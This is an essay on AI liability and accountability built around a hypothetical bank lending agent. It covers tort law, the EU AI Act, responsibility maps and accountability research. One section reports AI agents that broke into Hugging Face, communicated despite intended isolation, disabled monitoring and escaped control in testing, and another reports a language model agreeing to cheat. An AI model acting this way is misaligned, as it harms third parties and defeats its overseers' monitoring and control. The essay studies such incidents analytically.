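Suppose a fault in the lending agent would cost applicants $10 million in total. Precautions costing $150,000, such as a registration check and regular audits, would cut the probability of the fault from 5% to 1%. The expected harm would fall by $400,000, from $500,000 to $100,000, so the precautions are worth taking. These figures are invented, like the others in the bank's case.

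The bank, however, compares the $150,000 cost of the precautions with what it would save itself. Assume that it is strictly liable, that it can pay in full, and that the law compensates people for a wrongly refused loan, though it often does not. If a court or a settlement makes the bank pay in only 25% of cases, the precautions save it 25% of $400,000, or $100,000, so it skips them.

Traceability can change this decision. Better records, and refusal letters that mention the facts behind a refusal, might raise the chance of liability to 60%. The precautions would then save the bank $240,000, so it would take them. The saving equals the cost of the precautions when the chance of liability is 37.5%, and above that the bank would take them.

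| Chance that the bank has to pay | Its expected cost without precautions | Its expected cost with precautions | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $125,000 | $175,000 | Skips them |
| 60% | $300,000 | $210,000 | Takes them |
| 100% | $500,000 | $250,000 | Takes them |

But the bank will not volunteer to become traceable. Its cheapest option costs $125,000 at 25% and $210,000 at 60%, so better records would leave it $85,000 worse off. Applicants would gain $335,000, because their expected uncompensated harm would fall from $375,000 to $40,000. For society as a whole, the combined cost of harm and precautions would fall from $500,000 to $250,000, though the records and extra lawsuits would use up some of that saving.

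Applicants do not know that they need the bank to keep better records, so they are unlikely to pay for them, though in principle they could. They are also more likely to compare lenders' interest rates than their audit logs. The bank might be more willing to keep the records if they also let it recover its losses from the integrator. Otherwise the bank decides whether to keep records that leave it worse off, which is a good economic reason to make traceability compulsory.

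The benefit depends on the figures. If the precautions cost $90,000, the bank would take them even at 25%, because they would save it $100,000. Better records would then move money from the bank to the applicants it had wronged without making the agent any safer. That may still be fair, but the argument for better records would then be compensation rather than prevention.

### When the company cannot pay, or usually escapes

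Now suppose that the integrator is liable instead of the bank, and that victims can always trace the fault to it. The integrator is a ten-person firm with $2 million in assets. The fault would bankrupt it, but it can lose no more than that $2 million. Precautions that cut the chance of this loss by four percentage points are worth $80,000 to the firm, less than the $150,000 they cost, so it skips them. A larger damages award would not change its decision. The precautions would be worth taking only if the firm had at least $3.75 million in assets.

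Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 million, and could check the integrator's precautions, would charge about $500,000 without them and $100,000 with them. The integrator would take the precautions to get the lower premium. Shavell warns that insurance dilutes the incentive if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. An insurer would therefore want test results and incident records, much as an auditor would. Insurance also doesn't help when victims never sue, because harms that lead to no claims don't raise the premium, whatever the integrator does.

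When a company often escapes liability, the usual remedy is to increase the damages it pays when it is caught. If victims succeed with probability q, Shavell's rule raises damages from h to h ÷ q. A bank that pays in 25% of cases would owe $40 million instead of $10 million. The precautions would then save it 4% × 25% × $40 million, or $400,000, which equals the harm they prevent.

The rule works only if the bank has $40 million and the court can estimate how many similar cases never reached it. It also increases the reward for keeping poor records. If poor records cut the chance of liability from 25% to 5%, they would save the bank $100,000 with ordinary damages and $150,000 with damages fixed at $40 million. In the second case, the bank would also stop taking the precautions. A court could multiply damages further for companies that keep poor records, but only if somebody traced the harm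 anyway.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under negligence, the bank would pay nothing if it had taken the precautions a court considered reasonable. This makes precautions more attractive, because they remove all of its liability instead of four-fifths. In the example, the bank would take them once the chance of liability reached 30%, rather than 37.5%. Becoming traceable would cost it only $25,000. But applicants would bear the harm that still occurred despite the precautions, and the court would have to decide what care was reasonable and whether the bank had taken it.

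Many legal scholars have thought negligence a poor fit for AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives it a qualified defence as the main basis for suing the developers of general-purpose models. One of his reasons is that negligence covers any activity that foreseeably endangers others. A developer can do harm by running a model internally, failing to protect it from thieves or publishing its parameters, and product liability may not reach these cases because the developer has not sold anybody a product.

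He also argues that strict liability would suppress benefits that developers cannot charge for. Suppose a user asks a model for code that most people would use innocently but a few would use to attack someone. A strictly liable developer would pay for the attacks without collecting the full value of the innocent uses, so it would have a strong incentive to refuse everyone. A court applying negligence can ask whether providing the code was reasonable, all things considered. Weil, whose case for strict liability comes below, would answer this with subsidies for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove the developer's reason to refuse this particular request, and that legislators are unlikely to design one precise enough to do so.

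His argument about bankruptcy is more surprising. A very large harm could bankrupt even a rich developer, and a strictly liable company has no reason to care how far the damage exceeds its assets. Under negligence, extra precautions can still be worth paying for because they might persuade a jury that the company was not at fault. He gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion and a model that, with no safety regime, would have a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of damage. The two right-hand columns below follow from his figures.

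| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of the catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive regime, but a developer under strict liability would choose the basic one. A negligence rule would do better if courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the developer could then escape all liability for $50 million. Negligence would still give the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, although Ramakrishnan calls that incentive significant. By his own figures, the comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one and could save the developer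 at most $50 million in expected liability. Concern for its reputation might make up the difference.

He accepts that neither rule adequately handles harm on this scale. A developer that has caused more damage than it can pay for may take greater risks while the case is pending, because it has little left to lose and a big success might save it.

Claimants can sue under both rules in the same lawsuit. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit that does this.

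### Proving carelessness

A plaintiff suing in negligence has to show what the company did wrong, and the company holds most of the evidence. Independent experts are also hard to find because, as Ramakrishnan notes, many used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or need their cooperation to study new models. He expects the victims of shocking failures to find enough evidence eventually, but the expense could lead them to accept a low settlement or not sue at all.

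His solution is a *behavioural malfunction doctrine*. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could infer that the developer was careless, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Courts could recognise a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or a serious legal wrong if a human did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. Some courts already draw similar inferences from accidents that ordinarily happen only through carelessness.

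The doctrine would make liability more likely without requiring the victim to understand the model. The victim would still have to show that the model caused the injury, so the doctrine cannot replace records of what an AI agent did.

It might not help the baker, because she must first show that she was owed a duty of care, and negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting cases a "remedial black hole". In one of his examples, a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a consumer, and nobody has to pay under existing negligence law. He would extend the developer's duty to models that behave as a human wrongdoer might. Fraud would qualify easily, but confusing two company names looks more like an ordinary clerical error. He also suggests basing the duty on clear expectations of safety, which would give the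 baker a better chance, though a court might not regard accurate lending as a matter of safety.

### A reason not to look

Suppose the integrator is deciding whether to test its agent on thousands of pairs of similar company names. If the test reveals a fault and the integrator repairs it, the report will be good evidence of care, but if the integrator decides that the repair is too expensive, the report will prove that it knew about the fault. That makes it easier for the baker to win, and it may lead to *punitive damages*, which a court adds to compensation to punish outrageous or reckless conduct. A company that never runs the test avoids creating this evidence.

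Ramakrishnan's most serious objection to relying on liability is that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the risks of their models and from disclosing what they find. Manufacturers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test and report. Developers of advanced AI models in the United States face much weaker oversight, and they employ most of the people who could discover the risks.

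The effect extends to how a company releases a model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can log how people use it, and the victim of a cyberattack might obtain those logs. If it publishes the model's parameters instead, the victim may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Publication can therefore be safer for the developer even when it is riskier for the public. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not remove this incentive, and Ramakrishnan thinks the change could strengthen it, because a developer would no longer have to worry that a jury would consider the riskier form of release careless.

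His evidence comes from economic reasoning and experience with toxic substances, and he does not measure how much testing AI companies have avoided. Some of their conduct counts against his argument. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic delayed the public release of a model because of its hacking abilities. Liability has evidently not stopped these companies from disclosing risks, although nobody outside them knows what they chose not to investigate.

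Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make a developer pay extra damages if it harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent investigators. The integrator would then have a reason to run its test, because having no record of one would count against it. He doubts that such changes would be enough and concludes that the law should also require developers to investigate before anyone is hurt.

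### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil is more confident in liability, provided that the law becomes stricter. He would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and wider use of punitive damages, part of which would go to an AI safety fund. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares advanced AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law makes people pay for harm from these activities even if they were careful.

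According to Weil, negligence depends on whether the developer omitted a reasonable precaution, and some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent. In those cases, a court could not identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay, and so would have to consider whether to build or release the model at all. Shavell's standard economic model partly supports this argument. In the model, a negligence rule leads people to take proper care each time they do something dangerous, but they do it too often because they do not pay for the harm that occurs despite their care.

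Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

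The reply is convincing for a model that nobody should have released, but less so for one with large benefits and a moderate risk, such as the cancer detector Matthias described. A jury might reasonably excuse the detector's designers, and a patient it harmed would then receive no compensation. Strict liability would compensate the patient, but it might have deterred the designers from offering the detector at all.

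Another reason to prefer liability to regulation, given by Weil (2025) in *The case for AI liability*, is that liability adjusts to the size of the risk without requiring anyone to agree on that size beforehand. A regulator has to decide how dangerous a model is before writing a rule for it. Under strict liability, a developer can act on its own estimate and will pay if it was wrong. But a developer that believes its model is harmless will expect to pay nothing and take too few precautions. Insurers might correct this optimism if they had enough data to price the risk.

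Weil would use punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims or insure against the loss. Courts would award these damages when something smaller goes wrong. The podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) describes the idea as letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe for the same underlying reason. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion after it happened. A court could instead add $100 million in punitive damages after the smaller accident. At a 10% chance of that accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $10 million, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe.

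The calculation requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It also assumes that a precaution against the small accident reduces the large risk. In an online discussion of his proposal, Weil acknowledges that developers might eliminate the warning signs without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a filter might stop the $10 million accidents but leave their underlying cause in place. He would therefore link punitive damages closely to cases where the best precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger one. In the same discussion, he concedes that liability is unlikely to be a sufficient deterrent against disasters that come without near misses.

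Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to show whose system harmed them. Weil's proposal therefore depends on traceability as much as Ramakrishnan's does.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful test of liability after harm because several of the usual obstacles were missing. The victim was a technology company that could understand what had happened to it. The responsible company was rich and was soon publicly identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself announced the incident on July 21.

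Public authorities acted quickly because they knew whom to contact. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI by early August, directing it to keep everything related to the intrusion. California opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena in late September, and sued on November 16. The authorities didn't have to spend those months finding a defendant, and they could order the company to preserve its records while the records were still recent.

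California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks and misled the public about its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI says that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the case.

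The break-in happened even though OpenAI was identifiable. One incident cannot refute the theory that liability deters, since nobody can count the accidents that fear of a lawsuit prevented, but it raises the question of which determinant failed. If California is right that OpenAI knew the danger, the company must have expected its losses from an accident to be small compared with the benefit of moving fast. If OpenAI did not foresee the attack, it underestimated the risk, and even certain liability would have given it too little reason for caution.

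There is reason to think the expected cost was low. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical model that repeatedly enters somebody's online database. It destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and guard against it. He concludes that existing tort law offers the owner no redress. If Hugging Face's losses were mainly of this kind, the company might know exactly who was responsible and still have no good claim in negligence.

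The state's penalties are also uncertain. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation, and says OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count, for instance, each person the company misled, and reach a far larger sum. California also wants OpenAI to repay people's losses, give up any profits from the practices and change how it works. An order to change its practices could matter more than the penalties.

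The case provides mixed evidence on whether liability discourages disclosure. OpenAI published a technical report and invited outsiders to investigate, which is more openness than Ramakrishnan's argument would suggest. However, another company had been attacked and could have spoken first. The lawsuit also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. Boone notes that the attorney general cited its own report that some of its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less.

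The less visible incidents are probably a better test. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. In terms of Kun's sequence, the state's request came quickly, but the two sides still dispute the response.

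METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what an outside inquiry could achieve with OpenAI's consent. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company and examined more than a thousand records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

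OpenAI set the dates that the investigators would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators examined what the agents did, but not earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repetition. The report therefore traces the attack to OpenAI's agents but does not establish who at the company decided to run the tests under those conditions or what they knew, even though the public could identify the responsible company within weeks.

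METR acknowledges that its staff worried a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. As long as those researchers need an invitation, a company can decide whether to let them investigate it again.

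## Duties assigned before harm, and whether they change conduct

METR could examine the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI agreed to give it access. A law or contract could have settled beforehand who would investigate such an incident, which records they would see and who had the power to stop the tests. Such duties apply even if no victim sues and the company does not expect to pay damages.

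### Four claims in the upstream argument

The case for assigning duties before harm combines four claims:

1. Compensation cannot repair some kinds of harm.
2. Somebody must have the power to stop a system before it fails.
3. Records must exist before anyone needs them.
4. People decide better when they know that they will have to answer for the decision.

Later payment cannot repair death, serious injury, or some financial harm. If the baker sells her shop because she cannot afford to expand, compensation will not bring back her customers. More such harms become possible as AI systems gain control of equipment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, expects systems that design and run laboratory experiments, and warns that their reasoning could lead directly to dangerous physical actions. Where money can make up the loss, the argument from irreparable harm gives no reason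 to prefer duties in advance, and liability may be enough.

The power to stop a system is useful only if the person who holds it can use it quickly. Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 applications a month and 2% of the refusals rely on another firm's records. Each week of delay adds about ten wrongful refusals. The manager who notices the problem may need the integrator's help to switch the agent off, or she may hesitate because the bank no longer employs enough people to assess applications by hand. The bank can solve both problems before launch, but not on the day it discovers the mix-ups.

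Logging must almost necessarily be set up before harm occurs, because nobody can start logging today what an agent did last March. Companies still tend to leave such preparation late. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, conclude from a review of more than 300 works that current practice treats AI governance as an afterthought.

These three claims would justify assigning some duties in advance even if nobody worked more carefully as a result. The claim that these duties improve decisions is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be false. If a bank names a manager as responsible, she might become more defensive rather than more careful.

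### A responsibility map for the lending agent

A responsibility map is a document that names, before a system goes into use, who may authorise it, monitor it, suspend it and investigate its failures. British banks already keep a similar document for their senior managers. The bank's map for its lending agent might look like this:

| Power | Holder | When the holder uses it | What the holder needs |
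|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Chief risk officer | Before launch, and before the bank accepts a new model or a wider use | Test results on similar company names, and the right to refuse |
| Monitor | Head of lending | Every month, on a sample of refusals | The agent's logs, the source records and two analysts |
| Suspend | Head of lending, or the manager on duty | After two confirmed mix-ups in a month, or one that nobody can explain | A switch that works without the integrator, and staff who can assess files by hand |
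| Investigate | Head of internal audit | After any suspension or upheld complaint | Complete logs and a contractual right to question the integrator |

The chief risk officer does not investigate, because she approved the agent and has a reason to defend that decision. A duty manager can suspend the agent at night, but only the chief risk officer can authorise its restart. The map also needs a deputy for each holder, or the power to suspend will lapse whenever its holder is on holiday.

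Whether the map is useful depends on its last column. Suppose the analysts check 100 refusals each month. If 2% of refusals involve a mix-up, the sample has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. If the rate is 0.2%, the chance falls to about 18%, and the head of lending could easily go several months without seeing a problem that affects four applicants a month. She would need a sample of about 1,000 to have roughly the same chance as before. Anyone who agrees to monitor the agent should know these figures before signing.

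The bank should also test the map. It could suspend the agent for an hour on an ordinary working day and see whether the switch works, who notices and how many files pile up.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns parts of such a map into law. If the baker trades as an individual, the lending agent is probably a high-risk system under the Act. The Act assigns most duties to the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Here the integrator is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

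| | Integrator (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage the risks, test and document the agent, and put its own name and address on it | Assess how the agent could affect applicants' fundamental rights |
| Logging | Build the agent to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Oversight | Design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
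| When something goes wrong | Correct, disable or withdraw the agent, and report serious incidents | Suspend the agent if it presents a risk, and inform the integrator and the authorities |
| Applicants | Give the bank instructions for proper use | Tell individuals that it uses the agent in decisions about them |

The duty to tell applicants would give the baker the information that the refusal letter left out. The bank's fundamental rights assessment comes closest to a responsibility map because it must describe human oversight and how complaints will be handled if a risk materialises.

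The Act specifies what a log must contain only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance. For other systems, the integrator decides what to record, so its log could still lack the registration numbers. The six-month retention period may also be too short. If the baker first hears about the false default a year later from another lender, the bank may have deleted the log, unless financial rules require it to keep the record for longer.

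The oversight rules address the loan officer's position more directly. The integrator must design the agent so that overseers can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The bank must give overseers support as well as authority, and an officer with sixty files a day has a good argument that he lacks the support.

A deployer can become a provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways this happens, and the bank could do any of them:

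- It puts its own brand on the integrator's high-risk agent.
- It substantially modifies the agent, for example by retraining the part that scores applicants in a way the integrator never assessed.
- It takes a general chatbot that was not high-risk and uses it to assess individual borrowers.

The bank would then take on the integrator's duties, and the original provider would usually have to cooperate and supply information. This rule is sensible because the company that changes a system knows most about the change, but it could also discourage useful repairs. A bank that wants to add its own check on registration numbers may wait for the integrator to add it if the bank's lawyers fear the check counts as a substantial modification.

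Most of these duties do not yet apply. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They postpone the duties on logging and oversight, along with the practical effect of the right to an explanation. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists credit scoring among the stand-alone uses that must comply from 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Mills notes that the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models kept their original start date of 2 August 2026.

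The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the original Act too demanding and the amendments mostly cosmetic. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time. Companies have also gained sixteen months, which a bank could use to build the logs and train the overseers it will need, but the Act gives the bank little legal reason to hurry until December 2027.

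### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Upstream duties can also apply to the companies that build the most capable models. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require these companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

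In the map's terms, the evaluators would help to monitor, and the government would share the power to authorise. The waiting period would give them time to act. Without it, a company might be relying on a model before anyone had finished testing it.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. Suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover, and a rich company can afford testing and delay more easily than a new competitor. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's training. Rules limited to leading laboratories would spare most small firms and fall hardest on a challenger that was about to catch up.

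Whether the duties would work depends less on Amodei's motives than on who employs the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish what they find. If the laboratories controlled all three, Sacks would have a strong case.

### Answering before a decision and after it

Psychologists have tested whether people think better when they expect to answer for a decision. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, such as capital punishment and university tuition fees. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose opinions they did not know.

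The researchers also had half the participants write down their thoughts before taking a position and the other half do so afterwards. Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A one-sided answer scored 1, an answer that recognised competing considerations scored 3, and higher scores required some explanation of how those considerations were related.

| Expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
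|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Thinking was most complex among participants who had not yet committed to a position and could not guess what their questioner wanted to hear. Those who knew the questioner's politics tended to shift their stated opinions towards the questioner's views. Once participants had taken a position, having to answer for it made their thinking simpler, and they mostly produced reasons why they were right.

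All the accountable participants knew from the start that someone would question them, but they differed in whether they had already chosen a side when they set out their reasons. A bank should therefore do more than name the chief risk officer before launch. It should have her set out the arguments for and against buying the agent while she can still refuse, and to a reviewer whose opinion she cannot predict. If she first has to explain the agent's risks after signing the contract, she will probably defend the purchase.

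The improvement was modest. Even the best group averaged 2.05, below the score for clearly recognising two sides. The study also measured how complex people's reasoning was, not whether they were right, so a person could score higher and still argue for buying a faulty agent, which would not help the baker.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research and found that only some kinds of accountability encourage careful, self-critical thought. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask about people's decisions and take an interest in how those decisions are reached. In an interview with Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock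 said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing their number. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make this point about intelligence analysts, who may raise more false alarms if their superiors punish only missed threats. Suppose the loan officer has 100 doubtful applicants, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default, and he cannot tell which is which. If the bank blames him only for defaults, his safest choice is to refuse all 100, which denies loans to the 80 businesses that would have repaid them. He would have a reason to worry about both kinds of mistake only if the bank sampled refusals as well as defaults.

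### Answering for the method or the result

A regulator can ask whether the bank followed a sound procedure or whether its agent made good decisions. Lerner and Tetlock's review favoured asking about procedure, but a later, much longer experiment complicates this advice.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 people who forecast world events for ten months. The questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers trained all the forecasters and randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their method, their results, or both. They averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages for error. A perfect score is 0, and always guessing 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

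| Forecasters answered for | Average error |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Method | 0.330 |

People who answered for their results made the most accurate forecasts. Those who answered for their method were better at sharing knowledge, because their explanations helped others improve their own forecasts. A bank may want both benefits, since sharing knowledge would let one branch's discovery about similar company names reach the rest.

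In a separate comparison, forecasters who were accountable to nobody had an average error of 0.411, against 0.282 for those accountable for results. This gap is larger but less reliable. Chang and colleagues caution that the two groups were not well matched, and the unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback on their performance, so some of the difference may come from feedback rather than accountability.

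The method scores had weaknesses too. Half of each score counted activity, such as how many forecasts people made and how many links they included in their explanations. Chang and colleagues accept that a different way of judging method might have worked better.

Results are also easier to judge in forecasting than in lending. Forecasters learned the answers to their questions within months, but a bank may never find out that it refused a sound business. A rule making the head of lending answer for results would therefore have no effect unless somebody checked refusals against the source records.

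### Checking a machine's work

The loan officer's task differs from forecasting because he checks a recommendation that a machine has already made. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how badly people do this. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that told them what to do, but it failed to mention six events. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

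The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although the researchers had told them that the aid could fail and the instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid still made more correct responses overall than those without it.

*Accountability and automation bias*, a 2000 study by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the most direct laboratory support for making the loan officer answer for his approvals. But the bank's target makes him answer mainly for speed, which gives him a reason to trust the memo.

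Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, so it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

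### Distance from a dishonest act

People may also behave worse when they delegate a task to a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. Nobody else saw the rolls, so anyone could claim a six and earn more. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report for them.

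| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. People who wrote rules had to state the lie ("if the roll is 2, report 6"), whereas those who used the dial could ask for profit and leave the machine to work out how to get it. The 15% figure calls for some caution, because the dial had five settings between the extremes and the researchers counted each of them as partial cheating. Someone who chose the middle may have felt they were compromising rather than lying.

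*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also reports that in a later experiment with written instructions, the language model GPT-4 complied with 93% of requests to cheat fully, compared with 42% for human agents. Newer models may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding false reports reduced cheating more than a general reminder to be honest. In the die-roll task, the researchers found no evidence that people giving written instructions requested more cheating from machines than from humans, so how people delegate seems to matter as well as whether they delegate to a machine or a person.

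The experiments did not test accountability, since nobody in any group had to justify a report. But they suggest that a responsibility map should require the head of lending to approve the specific grounds on which the agent may recommend refusal. If she only tells the agent to "improve the profitability of the loan book", she can avoid thinking about whom it will refuse. Once she has approved the grounds, she will find it harder to say that she never wanted the result. One in four participants who wrote explicit rules still cheated, so the bank would need someone else to read the grounds she approves.

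### Senior managers in British banks

Banking offers evidence from outside the laboratory. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016. Regulators must approve the people in the most important posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank must keep a map of how these fit together. When a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish her if they prove that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

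Parliament originally required the manager to prove that she had acted reasonably, but it dropped this rule before the regime began. The final version is fairer to a manager whose staff deceived her, though it gives regulators more to prove.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators involved, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparable group of banks without the regime. Banks had also changed in many other ways since the crisis.

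The TSB case shows more clearly how named responsibility works. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new IT system run by a supplier in the same corporate group. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and service did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly checked whether the supplier was ready.

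This is close to the position of a bank that buys a lending agent. Abarca could not avoid responsibility by blaming the supplier, because overseeing the supplier was part of his job. But the regime was already in force when the migration failed, and the fine came five years later. The regime made responsibility easier to establish, but whether it made TSB more careful is unknown.

### Paperwork and what regulators know

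A bank could fill in a responsibility map, file it and carry on as before. Tetlock and Mellers warn that when people are held accountable only for following procedure, the procedure can become a bureaucratic ritual that protects them from criticism. British ministers have also been concerned about cost, and in 2025 the Treasury consulted on changes intended to halve the burden of the senior managers' regime on firms.

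Judging people by results is an incomplete answer, because they can manipulate results too. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. This produced steady earnings growth at the company's expense. A head of lending could similarly lower her count of mix-ups by sampling only large firms with distinctive names.

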